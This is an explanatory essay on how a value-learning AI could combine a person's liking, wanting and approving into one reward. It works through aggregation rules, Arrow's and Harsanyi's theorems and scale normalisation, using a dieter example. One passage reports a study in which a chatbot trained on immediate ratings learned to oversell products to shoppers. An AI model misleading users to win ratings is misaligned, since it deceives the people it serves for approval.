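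The solution is to multiply each type's weight by its own discount factor at every step. The system has to store only one extra number per type. By Friday, the dieter's liking has a weight of 0.5² = 0.25 and his approval has a weight of 0.9² = 0.81. Eating the cake is then worth 10 × 0.25 = 2.50 and refusing it is worth 5.40 × 0.81 = 4.37, the same as on Wednesday. If the discount factors never change, the system can just count the days, as Nandi suggests. Pitis's version also works when the factors depend on what the person does.

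Sticking to the plan has a serious drawback. After ten days, liking would have about 1/350 of the weight of approval, so the robot would hardly ever serve anything just because the dieter enjoyed it. Pitis connects this to a known result in economics that, under mild conditions, if an agent never departs from its plans, its preferences in the first period decide everything afterwards. It isn't obvious that the dieter on Wednesday should have that much power over his later self, even if he was right about the party.

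As a compromise, Pitis proposes mixing the old weights with new ones at each step. The share of the old weights is η, a number between 0 and 1. With η = 1 the robot always keeps to its plan, and with η = 0 it plans again from scratch every day. If the combination uses a discount factor of 0.9 and η = 0.9, then on Friday eating the cake is worth 4.0 and refusing it is worth 5.4, so the robot keeps to the plan. With η = 0.5, eating it is worth about 7.2, and the robot serves the cake.

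## Which rules have been proposed for combining the types, and do they work as claimed?

A system that has three scores for each state needs a rule for combining them into one. Nandi takes requirements for a good rule from fields that already combine preferences, then checks a few possible rules against them.

### Unanimity, veto and inequality aversion

Unanimity comes from economics, where its usual name is Pareto efficiency. If one state is better than another for liking, wanting and approving, it must also be better overall. Writing L, W and A for the three reward functions and R for the combined one, the requirement is that for any states s and t,

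if L(s) > L(t), W(s) > W(t) and A(s) > A(t), then R(s) > R(t).

The veto comes from constitutional law, where long-standing commitments can override the wishes of the moment. Nandi suggests giving approving, or some set of core values, the same power over the combined score. Nandi points out that even with a veto, a rule can meet Arrow's condition that no single voter be a dictator whose ranking always prevails, provided the veto applies only some of the time.

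Inequality aversion comes from welfare economics, where it means caring about how evenly people share a benefit as well as how big it is. For preference types, Nandi takes it to mean that the scores should stay "within a certain range of each other". Taken literally, this conflicts with unanimity. Suppose the three scores for a state may differ by at most 10. Then (5, 5, 5) is acceptable but (6, 6, 30) is not, even though it scores higher on every type.

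Kaliszewski (2024), in *On non-Pareto efficiency*, describes the same conflict for any scores that someone wants to combine into one number. Many standard rules belong to a single family of averages,

((x₁ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p), with p ≤ 1.

The power mean is the ordinary average when p = 1 and approaches the minimum as p falls towards minus infinity. Lowering p favours balanced options more, but an option that is better in every respect still scores higher. Kaliszewski rewards balance even more than taking the minimum would, by subtracting part of the total from the minimum. In the extreme case, the score is the minimum minus the average, so a perfectly balanced option gets 0 and every other option gets less.

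Kaliszewski tries this on the top 20 countries in the 2022 Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income. The United Kingdom rises from 18th to second and Norway falls from second to 12th, even though Norway does better than the United Kingdom on all three measures.

A milder requirement avoids the problem. A rule could prefer the more even of two states with the same total and still always prefer a state that is better on every type.

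### Eight rules for one dieter

Nandi's example is Bob, who is on a diet but has a sweet tooth. His rewards, in the order liking, wanting, approving, are:

- ate sugar: (5, 20, −10)
- saw sugar and resisted it: (0, −20, 5)
- never saw sugar: (0, 0, 5)

Nandi considers four rules. One uses wanting alone and another uses approving alone. The squared-distance rule measures how far each score falls short of 100, squares the three distances, adds them up and negates the total. The threshold rule uses the minimum of the three scores if that is below −5. Otherwise it uses approving if that is below 0, and the average if not.

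The table adds four standard rules: the sum, the minimum, the Borda count and pairwise majority. In the Borda count, which is also used to train AI systems, each type gives 2 points to the state it ranks first, 1 to the next and 0 to the last, and tied states split their points. Pairwise majority compares two states at a time and counts how many types favour each one. Nandi's post gives the winning state for only three rules, so the full set of scores, and the counterexamples and repairs that follow, were worked out for this reference.

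| Rule | Ate sugar | Saw it and resisted | Never saw it | Best state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanting only | 20 | −20 | 0 | Ate sugar |
| Approving only | −10 | 5 | 5 | Tie between resisting and never seeing |
| Sum | 15 | −15 | 5 | Ate sugar |
| Minimum | −10 | −20 | 0 | Never saw it |
| Borda count | 4 | 2 | 3 | Ate sugar |
| Pairwise majority (comparisons won) | 2 | 0 | 1 | Ate sugar |
| Squared distance from 100 | −27,525 | −33,425 | −29,025 | Ate sugar |
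| Threshold rule | −10 | −20 | 1.67 | Never saw it |

Five of the eight rules pick eating sugar. The sum picks it because the score for wanting, 20, is large, so a different scale for wanting could change the result. The Borda count and pairwise majority ignore the size of the scores, but they still pick sugar because liking and wanting outvote approving two to one.

That majority depends on how someone drew up the list of types. Suppose Bob's attitudes stay the same, but serving his goals and fitting his self-image count as two types instead of one, each with the scores −10, 5 and 5. The sum is now 5 for eating sugar and 10 for never seeing it, and the Borda count is 4 against 4.5, so both rules give a different result. Pairwise majority is tied at two types each. The minimum gives the same result either way, which is an advantage when nobody knows how many types there are.

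### Does approving have a veto?

According to Nandi, wanting alone and approving alone both satisfy unanimity and the veto, but not inequality aversion. Wanting alone does satisfy unanimity, but it gives approving no veto, so Bob's strong disapproval of eating sugar has no effect on the score. Wanting is a poor candidate for the veto because a craving is the sort of passing wish that a constitution is meant to restrain.

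Nandi offers wanting alone as a descriptive model of how people act. It would probably predict behaviour well, but mostly because Nandi's wanting scores come from behaviour. One reader of the post mentioned a soldier who obeys an order without liking, wanting or approving of it. Inverse reinforcement learning would infer that the soldier wanted to obey, so the model would predict his actions correctly but misrepresent his attitude.

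Ranking states by approving alone does give approving a veto, because the rule ignores the other two types. But it ranks resisting sugar and never seeing it equally, so a robot using it would have no reason to put the cake away, even though doing so would spare Bob a struggle. Nandi's version of unanimity allows this, because it applies only when one state is better on all three types. Approving alone fails a stronger version, which would require a state to rank higher if it is better on one type and at least as good on the others.

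A dieter might well rank never seeing sugar first, resisting it second and eating it last. None of the eight rules gives this ranking. Approving alone ties the first two, and the other seven rules put eating above resisting. Two of those seven, the minimum and threshold rules, look sensible as long as the robot can hide the sugar. If a guest has already put a cake in front of Bob, both rank eating it higher, because resisting scores −20 on wanting while eating scores −10 on approving.

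The −20 for resisting sugar may count Bob's craving twice, because it apparently reflects the same craving that already gives eating sugar +20. If resisting scored 0 for wanting, its scores would be identical to those for never seeing sugar, and both rules would rank resisting above eating. But then hiding the cake would have no benefit under either rule. Nandi invented the numbers to illustrate the rules, so they aren't evidence of which version is closer to a real dieter.

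### A target that is too far away

Nandi says that the squared-distance rule satisfies unanimity and inequality aversion but gives no veto. When two states have the same total, the rule ranks the more balanced one higher. For example, (5, 5, 5) scores −27,075, while (15, 0, 0) scores −27,225. But for Bob it ranks eating sugar highest, even though that is the most unequal of his three states. His scores span 30 points if he eats it, 25 if he resists and 5 if he never sees it.

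To see why, let m be the average of the three scores. The combined score is then

−3(100 − m)² − (L − m)² − (W − m)² − (A − m)²,

where the first term penalises a low average and the others penalise imbalance. Bob's average is 5 if he eats sugar and 1.67 if he never sees it. The higher average is worth about 1,933 points, and the extra imbalance costs only 433. His scores are so far below 100 that even a small rise in the average matters more than a large gap between the types.

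If the target is c instead of 100, eating sugar scores −3c² + 30c − 525 and never seeing it scores −3c² + 10c − 25. Eating scores higher when 20c > 500, or c > 25. So the robot would hide the sugar at a target of 24 but serve it at 26.

Setting the target too low breaks unanimity, because scores above the target count against a state. With a target of 15, a state that scores 20 for every type would rank below one that scores 15 for every type. The target must therefore be at least as high as any possible score. If Bob's 20 is the highest possible score, a target between 20 and 25 works. But if scores can go up to 100, as Nandi's choice of target suggests, no target can both preserve unanimity and keep Bob away from the sugar.

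### The threshold rule and its repair

The threshold rule violates unanimity, although Nandi writes that it satisfies all three requirements. In a state with scores (−4, −4, 0), the minimum is not below −5 and approving is not below 0, so the rule uses the average, −2.67. If every score drops by 0.5, to (−4.5, −4.5, −0.5), approving is below 0, so the rule uses approving alone and the combined score rises to −0.5.

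The rule switches from one kind of score to another without ensuring that better states score higher. States that get their approving score can reach almost 0. States that get the average are supposed to be better, but they can score as low as −3.33, as (−5, −5, 0) does.

The repair is to sort the states into tiers, compare the tiers first, and use the scores only within a tier:

| Tier | Which states belong to it | How to compare them |
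|---|---|---|
| Bottom | Minimum below −5 | By the minimum |
| Middle | Minimum at least −5, approving below 0 | By approving |
| Top | Minimum at least −5, approving at least 0 | By the average |

The repaired rule always satisfies unanimity. If one state is better than another on every type, its minimum, approving score and average are all higher, so it can't be in a lower tier, and it ranks higher if both are in the same tier. Adding 3.34 to every average has the same effect and still gives each state a single score. The state (−4, −4, 0) then scores about 0.67, which is above −0.5.

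This still doesn't meet the other two requirements. In the bottom tier, a low score on any one type is enough to rank a state low, so approving has no special power, and eating sugar ranks above resisting it as a result. In the top tier, the average ignores balance, so (30, 0, 0) ties with (10, 10, 10).

One can give approving a real veto by checking it first. Put every state with approving below 0 in the bottom tier, approved states with some score below −5 in the middle, and the rest at the top. Unanimity still holds, for the same reason as before, and Bob's states now come out in the order never saw it, resisted, ate it. (A weighted sum gives the same order if approving counts for more than three times as much as each of the other types.)

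But a veto this strong can do harm. For the woman whose parents taught her that rest is laziness, a day off might score (15, 15, −1) and a miserable day of work (−15, −15, 1). If approving is checked first, the rule selects work for her. Nandi's original order lets her rest because it tests for misery before disapproval. I don't think any ordering of the tests is right for both her and Bob, because his disapproval seems worth protecting and hers doesn't, and the three scores don't capture that difference.

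Thresholds also let small errors change the combined score a lot. With liking and wanting both at 20, lowering the approving score from 0 to −0.1 lowers the combined score from 13.33 to −0.1, and people's approval ratings are much less precise than that.

Another rule would give bad scores more weight without sudden jumps. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas transform each score with a function that magnifies losses and shrinks large gains, and add the results. For example, a positive score x could count as log(1 + x) and a negative one as 1 − e^(−x). Bob then scores about 1.8 for never seeing sugar, −22,000 for eating it and −485 million for resisting it. The rule therefore behaves much like the minimum, and would still favor eating the cake in front of him. Unlike the minimum, it satisfies even the stronger version of unanimity, because raising any score raises the total. In simulated environments,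 Smith and his co-authors found that their method avoided some problems of a method with thresholds.

### One evening or a whole month

The rules so far compare single states, but a learning system adds up rewards over time. It matters whether the system applies the rule to each day and then adds up the results, or adds up each type first and then applies the rule.

Taking the minimum across types can favour different choices depending on whether it is applied each day or to the total. Suppose a day with cake scores (8, 8, 0), a day with salad (0, 0, 8) and a day with a plain biscuit (2, 2, 2). If the robot takes the minimum each day and adds the results, cake followed by salad scores 0 and two days of biscuits score 4, so it chooses biscuits. If it adds up each type over both days first, cake and salad come to (8, 8, 8), with a minimum of 8, and the biscuits come to (4, 4, 4), with a minimum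 of 4, so it chooses cake and then salad. Most people would probably prefer the variety, though a dieter might not if one slice of cake would lead them to abandon the diet.

An ordinary learning system can maximise Nandi's rules only in their daily form, which gives each state one number. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that the overall form usually has no equivalent reward function. They rank policies (complete plans for what to do in each state) by applying a rule to the expected total of each reward. A single ordinary reward function can reproduce that ranking only if the rule is equivalent to a weighted sum of the rewards. The minimum does not meet this condition unless one reward is always the lowest. Neither does a rule that improves one reward only after another has reached a threshold, except in trivial cases such as a threshold that every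 policy meets.

Skalse and Abate's result concerns the whole ranking of policies. If the designer cares only about the best policy, and that policy always takes the same action in the same state, some reward function will make it the best. They think getting only the best policy right is too weak a standard, because systems in complicated environments rarely find the best policy and have to choose sensibly among imperfect ones. The designer would also have to know what Bob's robot should do before writing its reward function.

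The same issue affects the repaired threshold rule. With 3.34 added to the averages, an evening without sugar is worth about 5 and an evening with it −10, so two good evenings cancel out one bad one. The rule therefore no longer puts tiers first, though it may match how Bob thinks about his diet. To keep the tiers over a whole month, the system would have to do as well as it can on the most important objective, up to a threshold, before considering the next one.

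Ranked objectives with thresholds are hard to handle in reinforcement learning. Standard methods rely on the Bellman equation, which calculates the value of a state from its immediate reward and the value of the states that follow. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, report that the equation doesn't apply to the few earlier methods for such objectives. Those methods had no theoretical guarantees and sometimes failed to reach the goal. Tercan and Prabhu suggest fixes and a new algorithm, which they demonstrate on benchmark problems, but they say only that the algorithm has the potential to overcome the difficulties.

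### Two objections from readers

One reader of Nandi's post doubted that the right rule would be simple. The reader argued that whatever the types are, they all have to affect the same decision, so the rule for combining them could be very complicated and depend on factors unrelated to the division into liking, wanting and approving.

I think this is right, because a rule that takes only three scores must treat two situations alike whenever the scores are the same. But Bob might want the robot to serve cake on his birthday even though he likes, craves and disapproves of it just as much as on other days. The two people who turned down a holiday for very different reasons might also give it the same scores. A simple rule could still be useful if such cases are uncommon, or if the system can recognise them and add the missing information. To find out, researchers could collect people's verdicts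 on many situations and measure how much better a model predicts them when it is given more than the three scores.

The same reader wondered whether training that starts with only the things people approve of would produce an AI that cares too little about what they like and want, or whether it would be fine because people don't approve of bad things. Bob's case suggests that the AI would care too little. He doesn't approve of anything terrible, but he approves equally of resisting sugar and never seeing it, so the AI would learn nothing about the effort it could save him.

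Another reader suggested a layer of concerns between the types and the final decision. A concern is what a preference is about, such as health or sweetness, and a set of rules determines which concern matters more in each situation. The system then wouldn't have to combine liking, wanting and approving into one reward. Bob approves of not eating sugar, for the sake of his health, and doesn't care whether he sees it. Hiding the sugar doesn't harm his health and spares him the temptation, so the robot has a reason to hide it, which a threshold of −5 can't provide.

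The reader also argued that concerns would carry over to new situations better than scores for particular states. The conflict between long-term aims and immediate satisfaction is much the same for someone who wants to get fit but never goes running, or wants to speak a language but never opens the textbook. A robot that understood the pattern wouldn't need new scores for every activity. If a doctor told Bob that he could stop dieting, a robot that knew about his concern for health could work out that his disapproval would probably disappear.

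I find this the more promising of the two suggestions, but it solves less of the problem than it seems to. Never seeing sugar is as good as resisting it in terms of liking and approving, and better in terms of wanting, so the stronger version of unanimity ranks hiding the sugar above leaving Bob to resist it. It is harder to compare never seeing sugar with eating it, because never seeing it is healthier but eating it is sweeter, and the robot needs a rule for which concern should win. With three or more concerns, such rules could even produce a circular ranking, as counting attributes did for May's students.

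The reader also acknowledged some gaps. An addict who wants a drug without enjoying it might be seeking relief rather than pleasure, but the reader thought that wanting without liking would need more structure to resolve. Nandi also mentions someone who wants a racist acquaintance to change his mind and also wants to make him feel bad. Both wishes may come from the same concern, so a list of concerns doesn't help choose between them.

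### Ways to choose a rule

Nandi thinks the choice of rule should depend on the situation. One suggestion is to ask users which requirements matter most to them. Someone who thinks only pleasure has value would presumably give priority to liking, while someone who cares about living by her principles might insist on a veto for approving. The answers narrow the choice but may not settle it, since several rules can meet the same requirements and still give different results for Bob.

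Another idea is to find a more complete type of preference and fit the rule to it. Nandi suggests satisfaction in hindsight, or closeness to flow, the state of being fully absorbed in an activity. For example, the robot could ask Bob each morning how satisfied he is with the previous evening, and look for the combination of liking, wanting and approving that best predicts his answers.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested hindsight in a different setting. They trained one shopping chatbot to get good ratings immediately after a conversation, and another to get good ratings after a simulation of what happened next. A language model provided these ratings. Then 200 people each shopped with one of the two chatbots. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but had to ask the chatbot which products met it. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding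 whether to buy, and again after the buyers found out whether they had got what they needed.

| Training | Rating before the outcome (out of 5) | Rating after the outcome (out of 5) | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The regret rate is based on whether buyers chose to return the product. People were equally happy with the two chatbots at first, but the one trained on immediate ratings had learned to make products sound better than they were. This is strong evidence for asking later. However, hindsight helped here by correcting false beliefs, and Bob has no false beliefs about cake. Liang and colleagues also assigned people their requirements, so the experiment couldn't show how hindsight would settle a conflict between a person's own attitudes.

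Bob's answer may depend on when the robot asks. By the next morning he is still on his diet but no longer has the craving, so his satisfaction will probably be close to his approval. If the robot asks just after the last bite, liking may have more influence. Fitting a rule to hindsight therefore means choosing when to ask instead of choosing between types, though that may be easier. People can also misremember how something felt.

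Nandi also suggests giving more weight to the types that the system measures more accurately. This makes sense for several measurements of the same thing, such as Bob's smiles and his questionnaire answers about dinner. But accuracy has nothing to do with how much liking matters compared with approving. A robot that followed this advice would give Bob's enjoyment less weight because faces are a poor guide to pleasure, or because its camera was bad. A better camera could then change which dessert he gets. It would be better to treat an inaccurate score as uncertain, and to ask Bob when the uncertainty could change the decision.

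A more practical suggestion is to try a sensible rule in a relatively safe setting, watch what the AI does and adjust the rule. Nandi considers this more informative than working through invented inputs, and it probably is. The calculations for Bob can show that a rule breaks its own requirements, but they can't show how a household would react to a robot that hides the biscuits. Someone still has to decide whether the robot behaved well, and if Bob decides, he relies on either his hindsight or his meta-preferences.

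Meta-preferences are the most direct option, because Bob could say how he wants his preferences combined. Armstrong's plan relies heavily on them. But *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* describes a top-down procedure that needs a rule for the highest level, and no higher-level preference can supply one. The reader who expected a complicated rule also doubted that an AI could take the three types as given and learn meta-preferences to combine them.

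Asking Bob which attitude should prevail may also bias the result towards approving, whatever his views on sugar, because a meta-preference is usually a considered judgement and so is much more like approving than like wanting. Bob may also be a poor judge of abstract rules, much as people in the lottery experiment were poor judges of how best to convey their preferences to an AI.

Bob could probably answer questions about particular evenings more easily. The robot might ask whether he would rather have eaten or resisted a cake that was already in front of him. If he says resisted, that eliminates seven of the eight rules in the table.

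## Can the types be combined without a common scale?

Several of the rules for Bob add or compare his scores for liking, wanting and approving as if a point of each were worth the same. Changing the scale for one type can therefore change which state ranks highest, even if his attitudes stay the same.

A rule that used only rankings would avoid this problem, because stretching or shrinking a scale doesn't change the order of the scores. But a theorem the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951 limits what such a rule can do.

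### Arrow's theorem inside one person

Arrow was writing about voters. With preference types in their place, the conditions listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) are:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works whatever the three rankings are.
- Ordering: the combined ranking is complete and transitive.
- Unanimity: if every type ranks one state above another, so does the combined ranking.
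- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the combined order of two states depends only on how each type ranks those two.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no single type whose strict preferences the combined ranking always follows.

With three or more states, no rule based on rankings can meet all five conditions.

The dieter's desserts show why. He likes and wants cake most, then fruit, then the biscuit. He approves most of fruit, then the biscuit, then cake. Suppose the rule sides with liking and wanting and ranks cake above fruit. It must rank fruit above the biscuit, because all three types do, so by transitivity it must also rank cake above the biscuit. But he approves of the biscuit more than cake. Liking and wanting have therefore overruled approving on a second pair, and by independence they must do so whatever he thinks of fruit. Similar steps extend this to every pair. (Calling cake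 and fruit a tie wouldn't help, because cake would still come out above the biscuit. If the rule had sided with approving, the same reasoning would have made approving the dictator.)

Suppose instead that he wants the biscuit most, then cake, then fruit, while his other two rankings stay the same. He still likes and wants cake more than fruit, so cake must rank above fruit in the combined ranking. If cake also ranks above the biscuit, the combined ranking follows liking against the other two types, and the earlier steps make liking a dictator. If not, the biscuit ranks at least as high as cake and therefore above fruit. Only wanting ranks the biscuit above fruit, so wanting is then the dictator. These three rankings have the same pattern as the three attributes that produced May's cycle.

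Each ranking rule in Bob's table breaks one of the conditions. Ranking by approving alone is a dictatorship, and pairwise majority can produce a cycle. The Borda count breaks independence. It gives cake and fruit 4 points each, but if the dieter came to approve of the biscuit less than cake, cake would lead by 5 to 4, although his attitudes to cake and fruit hadn't changed. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, points out that the Borda count meets a weaker form of independence, which also takes account of how many options lie between the two being compared. The number of options in between is a crude sign of how strongly he prefers one to the other, and it depends on which other options are available.

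"Goethe's Faust, Arrow's Possibility Theorem and the Individual Decision-Taker" (Steedman and Krause, 1986) applies Arrow's theorem to a single person with conflicting rankings. Vienneau explains in *Faustian Agents* (2010) that Krause later allowed people to have different methods of choosing between their rankings, and called a person's method her "character". A value learner that took this approach would have to learn Bob's character as well as his rankings, and would still have only a descriptive model of his choices.

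### Ways to keep using rankings

The philosopher Susan Hurley argued in 1985 that Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to conflicts between a person's moral values. A voter can change her mind about two candidates, but a value such as equality can rank two fully described situations in only one way, so a rule for combining values doesn't have to work for every possible set of rankings. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, reply that people may not know the rankings in advance, and so may still want a rule that works for every possible set. This reply is even stronger for preference types, because Bob could lose his taste for sugar next month, and a company that sells household robots needs a rule before it knows its customers' preferences.

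Sometimes the options limit the possible rankings. Suppose the dieter can have no cake, a small slice or a large one. He approves most of having none, would most enjoy a small slice and most craves a large one. If each type ranks the options lower the further they are from its favourite in either direction, pairwise majority cannot produce a circle. Duncan Black proved this in 1948 for any odd number of voters, and showed that the middle favourite wins, which here is the small slice. This is a sensible compromise and needs no common scale, but the method works only when the options form a line, unlike a choice between cake, fruit and biscuits.

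Allowing a type to leave some pairs unranked doesn't seem to help much. *Plural identities and preference formation* (Binder, 2014) studied a person whose values give only partial rankings. It found that slightly modified versions of Arrow's conditions still produce a dictator, a single value that determines the combined ranking, including which pairs stay unranked. If approving were the dictator and Bob's approval didn't rank two desserts, his combined preferences would leave them unranked, however much more he liked one of them.

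### What would make the scores comparable?

Arrow's theorem no longer applies if the rule can compare the strength of preferences across types. Adding up the scores then meets all the other conditions. The sum ranks all states without cycles, puts one state above another when every type does, compares two states using only their own scores, and allows any type to be outweighed by strong enough preferences of the other types.

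Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that the impossibility remains even when each voter's utilities are cardinal, meaning they measure the size of preferences, if they can't be compared with other voters' utilities. With two states and an arbitrary unit for each type, Bob's 15-point gap in approval could be rescaled to 150 points or 1.5 without changing its meaning. A rule that has to give the same answer at every scale can therefore use only the direction of the gap.

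Some rules require comparing only the levels of the types' scores, not their units. The minimum rule depends only on whether one type's score is lower than another's. Median grading also compares only levels. Each state gets a grade such as "good", "acceptable" or "terrible" under every type, and its overall grade is the middle one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, median grading meets versions of all Arrow's conditions, but a similar impossibility result applies if voters are allowed to have very different thresholds for awarding a grade. So "good" would have to mean the same for pleasure as for approval. If Bob's scores are treated as grades, eating sugar has a median of 5 and the other two states have a median of 0.

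Hedden and Nebel doubt that amounts of very different things can be compared. They say it "seems nonsensical" to compare how much someone knows with how much pleasure she feels. They also discuss a theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya. It shows that if the scales are unconnected and the rule can't let tiny changes overturn a clear preference, conditions like Arrow's again imply that one scale determines the overall ranking, even if every scale has a meaningful zero.

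Hedden and Nebel escape the theorem by distinguishing two kinds of change. Bob's approval scores might double because the questionnaire has a new scale, or because he now feels twice as strongly. The theorem requires the combined ranking to stay the same in both cases, but only the first is a mere change of units, like switching from pounds to kilograms. Once a rule can respond to real changes, it can set an exchange rate, for example by counting the pleasure of one slice of cake as much as the approval Bob feels when he keeps a promise. Changing the questionnaire would not affect that rate. They don't say which rate is right, and they doubt that one method suits every case.

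The robot could try to learn the rate from Bob. If he says that an extra 4 points of enjoyment would exactly make up for losing 2 points of approval, then 1 point of approval is worth 2 points of enjoyment. A few answers like this could settle many other comparisons. But each answer is already an overall preference, so the robot has to trust that Bob has weighed the two attitudes properly. As with hindsight, the rate may also depend on when the robot asks.

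### Putting Bob's types on the same scale

Nandi says the three reward functions should be renormalised to make them commensurable, but doesn't say how. One common method is to rescale each type so that its lowest score becomes 0 and its highest 1. Another is to divide each type by its standard deviation, which measures how far its scores typically are from their average. For Bob, the standard deviations are about 2.36 for liking, 16.33 for wanting and 7.07 for approving.

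The table shows Bob's scores under both methods, in the order liking, wanting, approving, and what the threshold rule makes of them if its thresholds stay at −5 and 0:

| State | Scaled from 0 to 1 | Threshold rule | Divided by standard deviation | Threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ate sugar | (1, 1, 0) | 0.67 | (2.12, 1.22, −1.41) | −1.41 |
| Saw it and resisted | (0, 0, 1) | 0.33 | (0, −1.22, 0.71) | −0.17 |
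| Never saw it | (0, 0.5, 1) | 0.50 | (0, 0, 0.71) | 0.24 |

With the original scores, the threshold rule selects never seeing sugar. Rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1 changes the result to eating sugar, and dividing them by the standard deviation changes it back to never seeing sugar.

The 0-to-1 method changes the result because it moves the zero point, not because it uses the range instead of the standard deviation. Bob's strongest disapproval becomes 0, which is just high enough to pass the rule's test for approval. If the rule required a score above 0, eating sugar would score 0 and never seeing it would win. Never seeing sugar would also win if the designer divided each type by its range without moving the zero.

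The unit matters too. Once the scores are divided by the standard deviation, none is below −5, so the rule never uses the minimum, and resisting sugar ranks above eating it. Bob's robot would encourage him to resist a cake that a guest had put in front of him, whereas under the original scores it would have encouraged him to eat it.

The sum picks eating sugar under both methods. Bob likes eating sugar more than the other two states, which he likes equally, and he approves of it less than the other two, which he approves of equally. Both methods make these two gaps the same size, so they cancel out and the ranking depends only on how much he wants each state.

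Other methods treat mirror images differently. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli asked why anyone should equalise the gap between the highest and lowest scores rather than, say, the gap between the highest score and the average. If the robot equalised the gap between the highest score and the average, the sums would be 0.5 for eating sugar and 1 for never seeing it.

### Range or variance?

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) looks for a principled way to choose between these methods. It mainly concerns people who are unsure which moral theory is true, but tentatively suggests that the approach could also help combine goods that have no common measure. Its test is whether a method gives each theory an "equal say". The method that uses the highest score and the average fails this test because it gives more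 influence to theories with a few very bad options than to theories with a few very good ones.

They reject the range because it depends only on the two most extreme options. In their example, Sophie is 99 percent confident in a form of utilitarianism and 1 percent confident in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. The best and worst outcomes under the utilitarian theory are ten billion happy lives and ten billion lives of agony. If the two theories have equal ranges, a lie is as serious under the second as the whole gap between those outcomes is under the first. Under this method, Sophie shouldn't lie to a murderer at her door, even to save her family.

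Bob could have a similar problem. Suppose he gives an approval score of 5 to half of 100 states and −5 to the other half. His liking scores are the same, except that one state is bliss, at 100, and another is agony, at −100. If the robot equalises the ranges, the difference between approving and disapproving of an evening counts 20 times as much as the difference between enjoying and disliking one. If it equalises the standard deviations, the difference counts only about three times as much. Equalising the variances gives the same result, because variance is the square of the standard deviation.

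Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also have a geometric argument for variance. They treat a type's scores as a point in space, with one coordinate for each state. A type that is indifferent between all the states has no influence, and its point lies on the line where all the coordinates are equal. The straight-line distance from that line is proportional to the standard deviation, so types at equal distances have equal variances. But if distance means the largest difference on any one coordinate, the same argument supports the range. They prefer variance partly because an argument based on voting power also supports it.

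Whichever method the robot uses, it has to decide which states to include. Adding a day at the beach to Bob's list, with scores of (20, 10, 5), increases the range of his liking scores from 5 to 20, so the pleasure of eating sugar counts for a quarter as much. The sum is now 1.25 for eating sugar and 1.5 for never seeing it, which reverses their order although his feelings about both are unchanged. Dividing by the standard deviation produces the same reversal. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post by Stuart Armstrong about earlier work with the same three philosophers, notes that this is unavoidable, because any such method that respects unanimity and has no dictator must break independence. The post describes the work as a failure in one sense, because it hadn't found a clearly best method.

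The robot could instead rescale the scores for each decision, using only the options available. With two options, every type that isn't indifferent then scores them the same distance apart, so adding the scores amounts to majority voting and can produce May's cycle. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to set the scale once, across all the decisions a person might face.

Like majority voting, an equal say is easier to justify for people or moral theories than for a craving. Scaling scores to equal variance also hides real differences in strength. Two drinkers could end up with the same spread of scores for wanting, even if one has mild urges and the other thinks of little else.

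### Harsanyi's theorem and its price

Pitis's proof about discounting relied on a theorem that Harsanyi published in 1955. Under certain conditions, it makes a weighted sum the only possible rule. For preference types, the conditions are that each type follows expected utility theory, that the combined preferences do too, and that unanimity holds for gambles as well as for certain outcomes. The combined score must then be

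R = w₁L + w₂W + w₃A + b,

where the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ and the constant b are the same for every state.

In expected utility theory, the value of a gamble is the probability-weighted average of the values of its outcomes. If two gambles have the same average liking, wanting and approving, they rank equally on every type, so they must also rank equally in the combined preferences. The combined score of a gamble can therefore depend only on those three averages. It must also be the probability-weighted average of the combined scores of the outcomes, and only a weighted sum of the three averages (plus a constant) meets both requirements. Suzuki, in *A Measurement-Theoretic Modification of Harvey’s Aggregation Theorem*, states a version in which the stronger form of unanimity makes every weight positive.

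The theorem doesn't specify the weights, so the exchange rate is still undetermined. It also excludes most of the rules that protect Bob's diet. A weighted sum can't set a minimum for the lowest score or favor balanced scores. It also can't give approving a veto over the other types, since enough pleasure will outweigh any given amount of disapproval.

The squared-distance rule shows what goes wrong when a rule isn't a weighted sum. Suppose Bob can have a state that scores 0 on all three types, or toss a coin. If he wins, he gets 50 on every type, and if he loses, he gets −49 on every type. The average is 0.5, so every type favours the gamble. The rule scores the certain option at −3 × 100² = −30,000. It scores the gamble at

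½ × (−3 × 50²) + ½ × (−3 × 149²) = −37,051.5,

so it turns the gamble down. Imbalance between the types can't be the reason, because their scores are equal in every outcome. Squaring the distance from 100 makes the loss of 49 points count for more than the gain of 50.

The robot could avoid this by averaging each type's scores first and applying the rule afterwards. The gamble would then score −3 × 99.5² = −29,700.75, and the robot would accept it. But the combined preferences would no longer follow expected utility theory. For example, (10, 0, 0) and (0, 10, 0) both score −28,100, while a coin toss between them averages (5, 5, 0) and scores −28,050. The robot would rather toss a coin than have either outcome for certain, although it considers the two outcomes equally good.

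*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a post about combining many people's values into the goals of an AI, argues for keeping Harsanyi's conditions and giving up any extra term for equality. It warns that intuitions about how to share out good things may not apply to utility. The warning is fair because a utility function may already reflect that a second slice of cake is less enjoyable than the first. A rule that favours balanced scores could then count this effect twice.

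But Bob's scores may not be utilities in this sense. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) recall that Sen criticised Harsanyi's theorems as hardly relevant to social ethics. According to a reader's comment on *Harsanyi’s simple proof of utilitarianism*, the gist of the objection is that Harsanyi never connected the utilities in the theorem with well-being. Those utilities describe preferences between gambles. Nandi's liking scores come from faces, and the approving scores come from a questionnaire about states rather than gambles. An average of 0.5 on these scales doesn't show that Bob would approve of tossing the coin, or expect to enjoy the result more than the certain option.

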